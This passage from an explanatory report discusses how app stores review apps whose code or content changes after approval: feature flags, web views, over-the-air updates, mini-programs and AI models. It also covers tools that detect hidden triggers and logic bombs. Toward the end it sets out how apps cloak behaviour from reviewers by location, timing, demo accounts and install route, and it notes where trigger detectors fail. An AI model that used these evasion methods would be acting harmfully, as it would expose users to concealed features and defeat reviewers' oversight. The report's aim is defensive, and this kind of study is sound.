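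Replit's dispute ended more quietly, with Masad announcing on May 15 that the two companies had "worked things out". AppleInsider's *Apple's treatment of AI coding apps could be shifting with Replit update* (2026) notes that neither company explained what had changed. Gadget Hacks' *Replit iPhone App Update Arrives After 4-Month App Store Review Issue* infers from the apps Apple approved that a coding app may write and edit programs on an iPhone as long as the results run in a browser. This is consistent with Lovable, a rival that makes websites and web apps, getting through review without such delays, but not with Apple's refusal of Anything's browser version.

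### Was Apple protecting its revenue?

Critics had a plausible case that Apple was protecting its business. The coding apps compete with Xcode, Apple's programming tool, which had recently gained AI coding agents. They also help people make web apps, which can reach users without going through the App Store. Masad suspected that Apple's real concern was a feature, introduced in December, that let people build and release iPhone apps from their phones.

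Apple's demand that Vibecode stop generating software for Apple devices supports this suspicion. Anyone publishing that software in the App Store would still have to submit it for review, so generating it does not by itself bypass review. If Apple was worried about people running the software on their phones before review, banning those previews would have been enough.

A wish to protect commissions explains Apple's disputes with Replit and Anything poorly. The change Apple wanted from Replit sent users to the browser, where Apple generally earns no commission, and Anything's users were already publishing in the App Store, where Apple can earn one. Competition with Xcode explains the disputes somewhat better, though Apple could have had both that motive and a real security concern.

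Developers have little chance of settling the question in court. Gadget Hacks' *Apple App Store Takedown Lawsuit Explained* reports that in March 2026 a judge dismissed the music app Musi's case against Apple because the developer agreement lets Apple remove an app "with or without cause" if it gives notice.

### When to ban a capability

The best argument for Apple's approach is that a reviewer can detect a patching tool in an app but can't check how it will be used later. FireEye found JSPatch in 1,220 apps by scanning them, but nobody could have inspected the scripts their developers might send a year later. The ban also protects users when the developer is honest but an advertising company or a network attacker is not. In such a case, the harm would be done before anyone could prove misuse. Once the ban is widely known, a developer who disguises a patching engine also can't easily claim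 an innocent purpose.

VibecodedThis cites figures from the research firm Sensor Tower showing 235,800 new apps in the first quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. With that many apps to check, reviewers also need rules they can apply quickly, without investigating each developer's motives.

The developers' best argument is that the ban penalizes them for harm they have not done. A ban on JSPatch deprives all 1,220 apps of a quick way to fix bugs, including security holes, and FireEye had not found any of those apps to be malicious. Users are also exposed to a dangerous bug for longer if its fix has to wait for review. A criminal can use a method that the ban doesn't cover, and the fake advertising apps that Saleh found needed only a remote switch.

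Apple also has rules against deception, which it tightened in October 2026. *Apple's new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (Mendes, 2026) describes that update as partly a response to apps that had evaded Apple's guidelines and exposed people to harmful content. Such rules don't restrict honest developers, but a reviewer can enforce them only after finding the hidden feature.

A capability ban works well only if developers can tell whether they comply. The 2017 ban came close to meeting this standard. A developer could check whether a script from the server could call any native function, and remove the engine if so. The line was much less clear in 2026. *Updates to Vibe Coding Apps Rejected From the App Store* (2026) asks why Apple blocked updates to apps it had already approved, if they had been breaking a long-standing rule all along. It also cites a report that v0, a similar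 tool from Vercel, did not face the same limits. Technical differences may have justified this, but a developer could not have learned them from guideline 2.5.2.

TechBeacon's *Hot patching* suggests a way to reduce the burden on honest developers. Apple would search for unofficial patching tools during review but also consider offering a safe one of its own. If Apple inspected and signed each small patch within an hour or two, developers could make urgent repairs without a tool that can rewrite the whole app. Apple would need reviewers, or very good software, ready to check patches at any hour.

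## Code and content that stores allow to arrive after approval

A news app has to fetch new headlines every day, and an online shop can't wait for Apple's approval each time it changes a price. Apple and Google therefore let much of an approved app, including some of its code, change without another review. In return, they hold the developer responsible for almost everything added this way.

### What the written rules allow

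Guideline 2.5.2, the basis for Apple's 2017 ban, forbids apps from downloading code that changes their features. Two other Apple rules allow some of what it forbids. One is section 3.3.1(B) of the developer agreement, whose October version lets apps download interpreted code, meaning scripts that a program already in the app reads and runs (Apple, 2025). The scripts may not change the app's primary purpose, create a store for other software or bypass the phone's security features.

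The other is guideline 4.7, which lets apps offer "software that is not embedded in the binary". The binary is the compiled program that the developer submitted. Apple lists mini apps and mini games written in the web languages HTML5 and JavaScript, streaming games, chatbots and plug-ins. Emulators of old consoles and PCs may also offer games for download. This wording predates two 2026 revisions. MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) covers the June revision, and Rijo's *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* (2026) covers the October 16 revision. Neither article lists a change to guideline 2.5.2 or 4.7.

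Under Google's current, undated *Device and Network Abuse* policy, an app from Google Play may update itself only through Google Play and "may not download executable code", such as compiled Android program files, from anywhere else. The policy exempts code running in an interpreter or virtual machine that gives it only "indirect access to Android APIs" (the functions Android offers to apps), such as JavaScript in a web view. But scripts that an app loads as it runs "must not allow potential violations of Google Play policies". TechRadar's *Google cracks down on misuse of JavaScript, Python in Android apps* reported that Google would enforce this from October 15, 2021.

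That last condition is better read as holding developers responsible for violations even when a downloaded script causes them. Taken literally, it would rule out nearly every downloaded script, because a developer could always replace a harmless script with one that breaks a rule. Google can't mean that, since it expressly permits JavaScript in web views.

Apple is stricter on the Mac. Under guideline 2.4.5, Mac App Store apps may not download code or resources that add functions or significantly change the app from what Apple saw during review.

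### Feature flags and web views

A feature flag is a server-side switch that turns part of an app on or off. The developer of the puzzle game might build a new menu into version 2, turn it on for 5% of players and look for crashes before giving it to everyone. If the menu fails, the developer can turn it off within minutes. Changing the flag downloads no new code, so neither section 3.3.1(B) nor Google's ban on downloaded programs applies.

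Apple's rule against hidden features does apply. *Section 2.3.1 of the App Store Review Guidelines and Feature Flags*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, quotes an older version of the rule that banned "hidden or undocumented features". Apple has since added the word "dormant", which describes any finished feature turned off by a flag. To comply, the puzzle game's developer can describe the flag in the review notes and supply a test account with the new menu turned on. The reviewer then knows what the flag controls, but not who will get the menu or when.

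Apple's October 2026 revision distinguished more clearly between ordinary flags and concealed ones. The Japanese phone site すまほん!! reports in *審査後に「変身」する悪質アプリ、ついにアップルが強硬策* (2026) that guideline 2.5.19 specifically covers attempts to conceal undocumented features in the binary, for example by scrambling the code. A developer who documents a flag and leaves its code readable can make a good case that the guideline doesn't apply.

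A web view lets a server change more of an app than a flag does, because it can display a page that did not exist during review. Apple normally requires apps that browse the web to use WebKit, its browser engine, and expects an app to be more than a repackaged website. Within those limits, the page can change at any time, so disguised apps often use web views.

A page in a web view can do more than it could in a browser if the developer adds a bridge, which lets scripts on the page call functions in the app. A recipe page could use a bridge to open the camera and scan a barcode. Whoever controls the page can then use the camera too, within the permissions the user has granted. Google therefore forbids bridges in web views that load untrusted pages. One example it gives is a page whose address starts with "http://". Such a page travels unencrypted, so someone on the network could replace it.

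The page may also come from an advertising component that the developer did not write. Apple still holds the developer responsible, and says developers must check components such as advertising networks and analytics services. Google's *Providing a safe and trusted experience for everyone* applies the same rule to SDKs, the ready-made components that developers build into their apps.

### Over-the-air script updates

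An over-the-air update replaces part of the program itself. In an app built with React Native, this part is a bundle of JavaScript and images that draws the screens and contains most of the app's logic. When the app starts, it checks an update service for a newer bundle. It downloads the bundle in the background and usually switches to it the next time the user opens the app.

Microsoft's CodePush did this until the company retired it in March 2025. Expo, which makes tools for React Native, runs a similar service called EAS Update. Expo's customers can sign their bundles so that the app refuses any that someone else has altered. The developer, not Apple or Google, makes this signature, so it proves who sent the bundle but not that anyone inspected it.

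A new bundle can redesign every screen, but like any React Native script it can use only the native functions connected in the approved app. A screener can rely on this technical limit because it does not depend on the developer's honesty. It is much less reassuring for an app that already has access to the camera, contacts and location.

Apple's rules do not clearly allow these updates. A developer who sends a new screen this way can follow section 3.3.1(B) and still break guideline 2.5.2, because the screen adds a feature. Google's exemption for interpreters covers the update more clearly, as long as the new screen breaks no other Google Play rule.

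### Mini-programs and the duties of their hosts

Mini-programs are small apps that run inside a larger app, called the host. The best-known host is WeChat, a Chinese messaging app owned by Tencent. A diner can open a restaurant's mini-program in WeChat to order and pay without installing anything else from a store. WeChat downloads and runs the mini-program's scripts, and its developer may have no dealings with Apple.

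Tencent reviews mini-programs itself. Makers register with WeChat, upload their code and submit each version for approval before release. Tencent therefore sees code that Apple's reviewers don't, but it faces the same difficulty as Apple, because a mini-program can get settings and content from its maker's server and so can change after approval.

The host also has to keep its mini-programs separate from one another. WeChat itself may have permission to use the camera, the user's location and a payment account. When a mini-program requests one of these, the host must establish which program made the request and whether the user agreed. If one program can pass itself off as another, it gets the other's access, and the phone can't detect this because it treats all of them as WeChat. Two of Apple's rules address this risk. Rule 4.7.2 forbids a host to "extend or expose native platform APIs"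 to such software without Apple's permission. Rule 4.7.3 forbids it to share data or privacy permissions with any single program unless the user explicitly consents each time. *Apple updates App Store rules on data use, age-gating, external software* (Sifaoui, 2025) includes the limit on native functions in its account of the November 2025 guidelines.

The other duties in guideline 4.7 resemble those of a small app store. The host must:

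- filter objectionable material, let users report it and respond in time
- be able to block abusive users
- follow Apple's privacy and payment rules
- give Apple an index of all the software it offers, with a link to each item
- mark software that exceeds the host's own age rating and restrict it by age

Apple makes the host app "responsible for all such software offered in your app" and can reject the whole host if one program breaks the guidelines, so hosts have a strong reason to check what they offer. The threat is less believable against a host as large as WeChat, because removing it would cut off many people who had done nothing wrong.

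In November 2025, Apple added a financial reward, the *Mini Apps Partner Program*, which lets a host keep 85% of qualifying sales inside mini apps. To join, a host must get Apple's approval for a manifest, a list describing the mini apps it carries, and use Apple's purchase system and its tool for getting a user's age range. When a user asks for a refund, the host must send Apple information about how that person used the purchase.

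A mini app qualifies only if the host does not control its maker, directly or indirectly. This prevents a host from relabeling its own features to get the lower commission. It also limits the reward to code by outsiders, where the host's checks matter most. MacRumors' *Apple Announces App Store Mini Apps Partner Program* (2025) connects the program with a deal that lets Apple collect commission on mini games and mini apps in WeChat, so safety was probably not the only motive.

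A host that wants to add mini apps updates the manifest when it submits its own app for review, so Apple learns of each new one. But the manifest is of limited help to a screener, because the program's published terms don't require the host to send Apple the code of each mini app or report each new version. The host has to check the mini apps itself.

Apple also limits how central hosted software may be to an app. In the developer forum thread *Clarify 4.7 HTML5 Games, Bots, etc.*, a developer quotes a rejection in which Apple said that HTML5 games seemed to be the app's "primary purpose". Apple added that an app may not display other companies' software the way the App Store does. Under this rule, a messaging app that includes games is more likely to be approved than a catalog of the same games.

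Guideline 1.2.1 covers apps in which non-developers make videos, articles or simple games with the app's own tools. Apple treats even the games as user-generated content, provided that they don't change the app's core features. A screener can't assume that everything in this category is passive, because a game still executes instructions.

### Plug-ins, chatbots and downloaded AI models

Plug-ins add functions to an existing app, and the duties Apple places on host apps cover them as well. Screeners mainly need to know what the app lets a plug-in access. A plug-in that sorts email has to read the email, for example, but changing the colors in a drawing app requires no personal data.

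A typical chatbot app sends the user's message to a server, where an AI model writes a reply, and displays that reply without downloading any program. The developer can replace the model or change its instructions without changing the file that Apple signed. A reviewer can try only some conversations. Guideline 4.7 makes the developer responsible for the chatbot, and the rules on user-generated content may also apply. According to Rijo, the October 2026 text of guideline 1.2 explicitly covers apps for creating content with AI and requires a filter and a way to report offensive material.

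Some apps instead download a model and run it on the phone. The download is mainly a file of numbers, which code already in the app combines with the user's text or picture to produce a result. The phone's signature checks apply to executable code, so they don't cover these numbers, but replacing the numbers can change what the app does. For example, a photo app could download a model in May that sharpens faces and replace it in June with one that edits photos to make people appear nude, without any change to the app's code.

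Neither Apple's guideline 4.7 nor Google's policy mentions model files. Apple's closest rule, 4.2.3(ii), only requires an app that needs extra resources when it first starts to disclose the download size and ask the user before downloading. Google's examples of forbidden downloads are all program files. A screener therefore has to apply the general rules on content and hidden features to whatever the model produces. The developer is responsible for that output, even if another company trained the model.

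### Comparing the channels

In the table, "logged" means that someone keeps a record of each version, so an investigator can later find out what users received. Neither guideline 4.7 nor Google's policy requires developers to sign what they deliver after approval or to log every version.

| Channel | What can change | Does it reach native functions? | Can the store see it? | Is it signed and logged? | Who is liable to the store? |
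|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature flag | Which built-in features run, and for whom | Yes, any that the built-in feature uses | The code, but not future settings | Only if the developer arranges it | App developer |
| Web view | The whole page | Only through a bridge | The page the server shows that day | Only if the developer arranges it | App developer |
| Over-the-air update | Screens, images and most decisions | Those already connected in the approved app | The submitted bundle, but not later ones | Signing is optional, and the update service may keep old versions | App developer |
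| Mini-program, HTML5 game or plug-in | A whole small program | Those the host exposes, with Apple's permission on iPhones | On iPhones, the index, but not necessarily each version | Depends on the host | Host developer |
| Chatbot on a server | The model, its instructions and its replies | Only if the app acts on the replies | A few test conversations | Depends on whoever runs the server | App developer |
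| Downloaded AI model | How the app responds to text, pictures or sound | Only if the app acts on the results | The model available during review | Only if the developer arranges it | App developer |

Suppose the puzzle game's developer wants to send an over-the-air update with a new payment screen. The answers in the table are the same whatever the screen sells, but the risk depends heavily on how the player pays.

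The new screen might sell hints through Apple's purchase system, which the approved game already uses. Apple handles the payment, so it can control the sale even though it has not seen the new screen. For instance, developers who use Apple's *Advanced Commerce API*, a purchase system for large catalogs, must submit new product identifiers, new business models and significant price changes to Apple. A script that needs Apple to collect the payment can't avoid this check.

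The screen might instead ask for a card number and send it to the developer's server. This takes only text boxes and an internet connection, so the update needs no new native function. Selling hints this way breaks guideline 3.1.1, which requires Apple's purchase system for digital extras. But guideline 3.1.3(e) requires another payment method, such as card entry, for physical goods like a cardboard jigsaw puzzle, so a screen built to steal card numbers could look exactly like a legitimate shop.

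The developer should therefore submit the payment screen as a new version. Apple requires a description of new features anyway, and review usually takes less than a day, which is a short delay for a screen that handles money. The developer could reasonably correct a misspelled button on the same screen later with an over-the-air update. If a payment company supplied the screen as a component, the game's developer would still be responsible for it.

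### Who can judge an app's primary purpose

Even the card-stealing screen would leave the game's primary purpose unchanged, since players would still be solving puzzles. Section 3.3.1(B) is therefore a poor test for harmful additions to an otherwise ordinary app. It works better when the whole app changes, as when the puzzle game becomes a casino.

Apple has used the idea since at least 2010. Its developer agreement from that year, which MacStories reproduces, required newly permitted scripts to fit the app's "intended and advertised purpose". The word "advertised" gives a reviewer something to check. A store page that advertises 500 puzzles is evidence about the app's purpose, whatever the developer says later.

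The comparison is much harder for an app with a broad purpose. WeChat already offers messages, payments and other companies' programs, so hardly any new function would be out of place. An app can also turn from a puzzle game into a betting service over ten updates that each look minor next to the one before. A reviewer should therefore compare the latest update with the version Apple last approved.

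The developer first decides alone whether an update needs review, and usually wants to release it quickly. For a mini-program, the host can then make its own judgment. Apple may not look at the update until the developer submits another version, someone complains, or Apple rechecks the app, and by then people may have used the update for months.

*Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) argues that Apple's review can't prevent bait-and-switch and can only police it afterwards. This is largely right about content that arrives later, though review can still catch a hidden feature in the submitted file. Tsai quotes a WIRED investigation of apps that posed as language tutors or workout coaches and made sexual deepfakes for some users. The network behind them seems to have published such apps for about a year. Anyone who saw both versions could have seen that the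 purpose had changed, so a more precise definition would not have helped.

Definitions matter more to honest developers. Tsai also quotes Phillip Shoemaker, a former head of Apple's app review, who wrote the guidelines and says he kept them "gray on purpose". He wanted to give reviewers room to judge new kinds of apps, and feared that bad actors would exploit the exact wording of stricter rules. But he thinks this flexibility works only if reviewers tell developers what they saw. With an over-the-air update, the developer has to decide whether the guidelines allow it before any reviewer is involved, so that explanation comes too late.

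More concrete conditions would help with most updates. A store could require a new review whenever an update takes payments in a new way, asks for a new kind of personal data, raises the app's age rating or uses a native function for a new purpose. Developers could check these conditions before sending an update. The primary-purpose rule would still cover unforeseen cases.

Enforcing such conditions would require a record of what developers sent. A store could collect a copy of every script bundle and have phones refuse any bundle missing from the collection. Developers could still release urgent fixes at once, and investigators could later determine which code ran on a given day. The record would not include web pages, remote settings or a chatbot's replies, so a developer could evade it by moving the forbidden behavior to a server.

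## Searching a submitted app for hidden triggers and code loaders

Unlike a server, which the developer can change at any time, the submitted file stays fixed, so a store can examine it for as long as it likes. A sensible inspection starts with automatic checks that take little effort and leaves the more laborious human review for last. The screener lists what the app can reach, looks for code that loads other code and for conditions that guard sensitive actions, runs the app with those conditions met, and gives a person whatever is still unexplained. Most published research on this concerns Android because its apps are easier to take apart than iPhone apps.

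### What the app can reach

An Android app has to declare the permissions it requests, such as reading contacts or receiving text messages. A tool can quickly read this list and then search the code for the functions that use each permission. If the puzzle game requests permission to receive text messages, the screener can ask its developer why before anyone opens the game.

The list of permissions is less useful when an app needs them for its stated purpose. *TriggerScope* (Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical navigation app for soldiers that shows the shortest route until a fixed date and a longer one after it. Any navigation app reads the user's location and contacts a server, so this app's permissions don't look odd. Harmful behavior that runs only under such narrow conditions is called a logic bomb.

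The team tried three existing tools on 14 malicious apps with logic bombs and on more than 9,000 ordinary apps from Google Play. Kirin, which applies rules to an app's permissions, missed 8 of the malicious apps and flagged 6.4% of the ordinary ones. DroidAPIMiner, which uses machine learning to compare the functions an app calls with those in known malware, missed 11 and flagged no ordinary apps. FlowDroid, which traces private data to the places where it leaves an app, missed only 2 of the 9 malicious apps it managed to process, but it flagged 69% of the ordinary ones. The comparison is a little unfair, since FlowDroid is not a malware detector and 14 examples are very few to learn from. Still, ordinary apps send private data so often that a screener can't treat every such flow as suspicious.

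### Code that loads other code

An app uses dynamic code loading when it fetches or unpacks code while running, then executes it. *Execute This!* (Poeplau, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2014) lists five ways an Android app can do this. It can open a file of Java code, load code from another installed app, run machine code, start a separate program, or request the installation of another app. Loading Java code requires particular Android functions, which a tool can find in the submitted file. Machine code is much harder to check because nothing at that level separates code from data.

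The researchers examined 1,632 Google Play apps, each with over a million installations. Of these, 151 (9.25%) loaded code so carelessly that an outsider could have replaced it with malicious code. The share that loaded code at all, safely or not, must have been higher. One common mistake was to trust another installed app because it had the expected name, without checking who had made it. The team devised two attacks that would have endangered more than 30,000 apps.

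Many apps loaded code for legitimate reasons. In April 2013, for example, Facebook sometimes installed updates directly instead of through Google Play. Poeplau and colleagues concluded that a store can't treat a loader as a sign of malice.

Google's current ban on executable code from outside Google Play makes the decision easier, because the screener mainly has to find out where the code comes from. If it is packed inside the submitted file, the screener can unpack and inspect it. If it comes from the developer's server, the app breaks the rule whatever the code does. If the app works out the file's name or address only as it runs, a static search finds the loader but not what it will load, so the screener has to watch a test run or ask the developer. Poeplau and colleagues also built a modified version of Android that checks outside code before running it, which would protect users even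 if a screener missed the loader.

### How trigger detection works

TriggerScope, the tool built by Fratantonio and colleagues, concentrates on the condition and pays less attention to the behavior it controls. A logic bomb needs a condition that is rarely true, and such conditions are unusual in ordinary code. For the soldiers' navigation app, the analysis goes as follows:

1. The tool works through the code using symbols instead of actual values, a method called symbolic execution. This recovers meaning that was lost when the developer compiled the app. The developer wrote "if today is after December 22, 2016", but the compiled code only tests whether a certain number is zero. By tracking where the number came from, the tool reconstructs the comparison of dates.
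2. For each block of code, the tool works out what must be true for the block to run. Let *q* be whatever must hold for the app to reach the date check, and let *p* mean that the date has passed. The long route requires *p* ∧ *q* (both are true), and the short one requires ¬*p* ∧ *q* (*q* is true but *p* is not). The code that then draws the map runs in either case. Its condition, (*p* ∧ *q*) ∨ (¬*p* ∧ *q*), simplifies to *q*, so the tool does not treat the map drawing as dependent on the date.
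3. The tool keeps only the narrow conditions. These compare the current time with a fixed date, the phone's location with a fixed area, or a text message with a fixed pattern. A game that does something every few seconds also depends on the time, but it is not suspicious.
4. The tool checks whether the condition controls a sensitive action, either directly or by changing a value that the app tests later. Its list of sensitive actions is broad and includes anything that needs a permission or touches a file.
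5. Finally, it discards a few harmless patterns, such as comparing a stored date with zero to see whether the app has set it yet.

The team ran TriggerScope on 9,582 Google Play apps that used the time, the location or text messages, and it finished analyzing 9,327 of them within the limit of one hour per app. It flagged 35, or 0.38%. If it had flagged every app with a condition on these inputs, it would have flagged 1,386. It also flagged all 14 malicious apps in the test. A team working for the US defense research agency DARPA had written 11 of these to resemble state-sponsored spyware, and the other three were real malware.

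Two of the 35 flagged apps had backdoors. RemoteLock let owners lock and unlock their phone by texting a keyword of their choice, but a long fixed message also unlocked any phone with the app. MyRemotePhone sent the phone's location to anyone who texted it certain words. The researchers still counted all 35 as false alarms, so their false-alarm figure is slightly too high.

The evidence on missed triggers is weaker. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each of 20 randomly chosen apps in which TriggerScope had found no suspicious check, and found no missed triggers. With so small a sample, the true miss rate among such apps could still be as high as 14%. TriggerScope detected all 14 malicious apps, but it could still miss up to 19% of similar ones. DARPA's test apps also used only dates, places and text messages as triggers, which are the inputs TriggerScope can analyze.

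### Tools that look for unusual branches

A tool that looks only for known triggers will miss new ones. In *Dark Hazard*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2017) criticize earlier static tools for relying on triggers or hidden behaviors that researchers already know. Some apps, for example, check for signs of an emulator or for the absence of a human user.

The tool HSOMiner uses machine learning to judge each branch in an app, a point where the program takes one of two paths. In ordinary code, the condition is usually related to what follows. For example, an app checks whether the contact list is empty, then displays the contacts. A hidden trigger may check the date and then read the contacts, which has no obvious connection, and the two paths often behave very differently. Neither clue is reliable alone, so HSOMiner combines many such clues.

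*Difuzer* (2021) describes a tool that follows sensitive information through an app to the conditions that use it, then uses anomaly detection to pick out conditions that differ from the usual pattern. The tool takes less than 35 seconds per app.

| Tool | Apps examined | What it found | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriggerScope | 9,327 ordinary apps and 14 malicious ones | 35 flagged ordinary apps, two of them with backdoors, and all 14 malicious apps | 0.38% false alarms, no known misses |
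| HSOMiner | 338,354 apps | Hidden sensitive operations in 18.7% of apps | Over 98% of flags correct, over 94% of cases found |
| Difuzer | Malicious and ordinary apps | Logic bombs among up to 30% of its flags, and 8 adware apps that Google then removed | 99.02% of flags correct |

In the last column, a flag can be "correct" even if the app is not malicious. When Difuzer reported a suspicious hidden operation, it was right 99% of the time, but at least 70% of those operations were not logic bombs. HSOMiner's 18.7% is probably not a malware rate either, since that would mean nearly one app in five was malicious.

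Later studies also cast doubt on TriggerScope's low false alarm rate. Other researchers rebuilt it as open-source software, ran it on more than 500,000 Android apps and got too many false alarms for automatic use. When they adjusted it to raise fewer, it missed considerably more logic bombs. TriggerScope's original team saw no significant fault in the rebuilt version. *Difuzer* reports that TriggerScope raises many more false alarms than Difuzer and finds fewer logic bombs.

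Researchers can't easily tell which tool is best because they seldom know how many logic bombs a collection of real apps contains. *TriggerZoo* (2022) addresses this with a set of Android apps into which a program has inserted logic bombs. This allows fair comparisons, but the inserted bombs may be easier to find than ones written by a criminal who has studied the tools.

### Running the app with the condition met

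Once a tool has identified the condition, a tester can make it true, which takes far less work than trying the 2.6 million situations in which the puzzle game might behave differently. If the static search finds a check for March 1, the tester sets the test phone's clock to that date and looks for the casino. Fratantonio and colleagues confirmed RemoteLock's backdoor this way, by texting the fixed message to a locked phone and watching it unlock.

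Static analysis can also help the tester choose which findings to follow up. *Demystifying Hidden Sensitive Operations in Android apps* (2022) describes HiSenDroid, a tool that searched thousands of malicious and ordinary apps and found code meant to avoid dynamic analysis. Using FlowDroid, the researchers showed that some of the hidden operations leaked private data. Without HiSenDroid, an analyst would have had trouble finding these leaks among FlowDroid's many false alarms, and a test run might never have triggered them.

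A trigger can be hard to meet even when the screener knows about it. Some banking trojans check whether they are on a test device, and others activate only for users in a particular country. The screener can change the values the emulator returns to the app, or force the app to run the code behind the trigger. A forced run may crash, however, because the app has skipped steps that prepare the data it needs.

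TriggerScope can't fully analyze machine code, code that the app loads later, or functions that the app selects by name as it runs. It also can't detect a decision made on a server. Fratantonio and colleagues reply that the app must still contain a check for the server's signal, and that they could extend the tool to find it. The app does need that check, but finding it would help much less than finding a check for a fixed date, because legitimate apps constantly check server replies for feature flags, prices and error messages.

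### Why intent is the hard part

One of the apps that TriggerScope flagged displayed a welcome message when the user arrived at Yamagata Station in Japan. The tool cannot distinguish this from spyware that waits until a soldier enters a war zone. Other flagged apps counted down to an event, expired on a certain date, or read incoming text messages for a bank's login codes. In each case the tool had correctly found a narrow condition guarding a sensitive action, but the condition served a legitimate purpose.

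A person can compare the trigger with the app's description. Users of a railway app would probably expect a greeting at the station. Users of RemoteLock expected a text message to unlock their phone, but not a second message that they had not chosen and could not change. The developer may have added it to help customers who had forgotten their keyword. A screener doesn't need to settle this, because the backdoor is dangerous whatever its purpose. Apple's rule against undocumented features also applies regardless of motive.

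The tool's report should therefore contain the condition, the action it controls and its location in the code. *Improving Logic Bomb Identification in Android Apps via Context Aware Anomaly Detection* similarly treats logic bomb detection as a way to locate malicious code within an app rather than only to label the whole app. A finding such as "reads contacts if the date is after March 1" gives a reviewer with nine minutes something specific to check, which a score such as "suspicious: 87%" does not.

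### How many honest apps a store would flag

Apple reviewed about 9.1 million submissions in 2025. Suppose, for illustration, that a trigger detector flags 0.5% of honest submissions and catches 95% of those with a harmful trigger. It would flag about 45,500 honest submissions a year. How many harmful ones it would catch depends on how common they are:

| Submissions with a harmful trigger | Harmful ones flagged | Honest ones flagged | Share of flags that are harmful |
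|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 8,600 | about 45,500 | 16% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 860 | about 45,500 | 2% |

If the store rejected every flagged submission, it would therefore turn away at least five honest ones for each harmful one, and perhaps more than fifty. Instead, it could have people review every flagged submission. At an hour each, 45,500 honest submissions would take about 25 full-time reviewers, and Apple had over 500 in 2023. Many submissions are updates, so the store could also keep a record of the triggers it had cleared and flag only new ones. The detector is still worth using at this rate of false alarms, provided that rejections aren't automated.

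The conclusion depends on a low false alarm rate. If a tool flagged 18.7% of submissions, as HSOMiner did with apps, people would have to examine 1.7 million a year. The 95% figure is also optimistic for a detector in regular use, because developers of harmful apps would learn what it catches and change their triggers.

### Asking developers for proofs

A store could instead make developers prove that their apps can't do certain things. In formal verification, someone writes a precise claim about a program and a mathematical proof of it, and a small program called a proof checker confirms every step. The proof covers all inputs, including every date and place, so reviewers don't have to guess what might trigger hidden behavior. Until recently, this took too much work to be practical. The proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 20 person-years.

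AI has greatly reduced the effort that formal verification takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic and the company Theorem did the work together in a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

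The team started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed random data to a library to see whether it crashes. Software turned each test into the claim that it would never crash on any input up to 64 megabytes. Claude wrote the proof, and the proof checker Rocq verified it. If Claude found a real bug, it fixed the library and proved the claim for the repaired version. Claude found hundreds of bugs, including some that years of testing had missed.

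A library can contain a bug even when a proof about it is correct. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, give the example of a fuzz test that opens a piece of data, reads from it once and closes it, with a proof that this never crashes. But the library limits each read to the total size of the data instead of the part that remains. If the data is 64 bytes long and a program reads 40 bytes twice, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. The proof doesn't cover this because it concerns only a single read. Lim and colleagues therefore propose claims that cover every permitted sequence of calls, and they have published test programs of this kind for 29 libraries. They expect these broader claims to be harder to prove.

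The app store has to write the claim that the developer must prove, because a dishonest developer would otherwise prove something true but irrelevant. Useful claims include that the app never loads outside code, that it never reads the contacts, or that it turns on the camera only after the user taps a certain button. A proof of the last claim would rule out any hidden trigger that turns on the camera at a particular date or place without that tap.

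For a server-side switch, a proof would have to hold for every reply the server might send. A puzzle game with an open web view can display any page, including a casino, so no human or AI can prove that it never will. The developer could still prove that no server reply makes the game read the user's contacts. Proofs can therefore limit a switch's access to the phone's data and functions, but they can't limit the content it displays.

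A proof also can't show that an app serves its advertised purpose unless somebody has defined that purpose exactly. For the soldiers' navigation app, the store would need a precise claim that the route is always the shortest. Such a definition is possible for routes but hard to imagine for a social network or a chatbot.

Proofs also face practical obstacles. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts a typical proof at about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, and most phone apps are much larger. It also notes that the proofs don't cover programs that do several things at once, code linked in when the program starts, or hardware faults. Phone apps normally involve the first two. For now, a store could more realistically ask for proofs about a few risky components, such as the code that opens images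 sent by strangers.

The store must also be able to trust its proof checker. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) examines a similar system in Linux, where users submit small programs to run inside the operating system's core. If Linux's own analysis can't show that a program is safe, the user can supply a proof. The researchers found 13 bugs in the proof checker, which accepted some steps without checking them, and showed that forged proofs could get unsafe programs accepted. They built a replacement, also called Keel, and proved it correct. It rejects the forged proofs and is 1.3 times as fast as the old checker.

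AI may help more in the near term by reading code than by proving things about it. The bugs Claude has found show that a model can follow compiled code closely, which NIST in 2019 considered difficult even for the best tools. A model could also compare a suspicious condition with the app's store description and suggest whether the description explains it. But it is easier to judge whether code crashes than what it is for, so success at finding bugs does not show how often a model would mistake a station greeting for spyware. A store could measure this error rate with planted apps before letting a model clear any app on its own.

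## Apps that behave differently for reviewers, by place, time or account

Searching the submitted file can't show what the developer's server will send to the app later, and the server can send something different to each phone. This makes it easier to cloak an app, which means showing reviewers a harmless version and chosen users a different one.

A developer can cloak an app without identifying individual reviewers, by hiding the behavior from everyone except a group that reviewers rarely belong to, such as people in a certain country or people who have just tapped a certain ad.

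### How an app or server can tell a reviewer from a user

Some of the stores' own procedures help developers detect a review. Developers supply the demo account, so they know which account the reviewer will use. Apple's submission website also changes an app's status to "In Review" when the inspection starts, so developers know when to hide prohibited behavior.

| Signal | Why reviewers stand out | Trace it can leave | Test that can expose it |
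|---|---|---|---|
| Place | They work from a few known offices | A check of location, region or time zone, or none if the server uses the internet address | Open the app from other places |
| Time | Most reviews end within a day | A date check in the code, or a request for settings at each start | Open it again weeks later |
| Account | They use the demo account | Different server replies to different accounts | Sign up as a new customer |
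| Route of arrival | They don't come from an ad | Code that reads where the installation came from and sends this to the server | Install the app through its ads |

None of these traces is strong evidence alone, because legitimate apps leave them too. A location check can be the hardest to find in the app's file, because the server can do it instead. Every server receives the internet address of the phone that contacts it and can estimate the country from that address. The screener then sees only a request for settings and a reply, just as with a legitimate feature flag.

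### Apps that check the place

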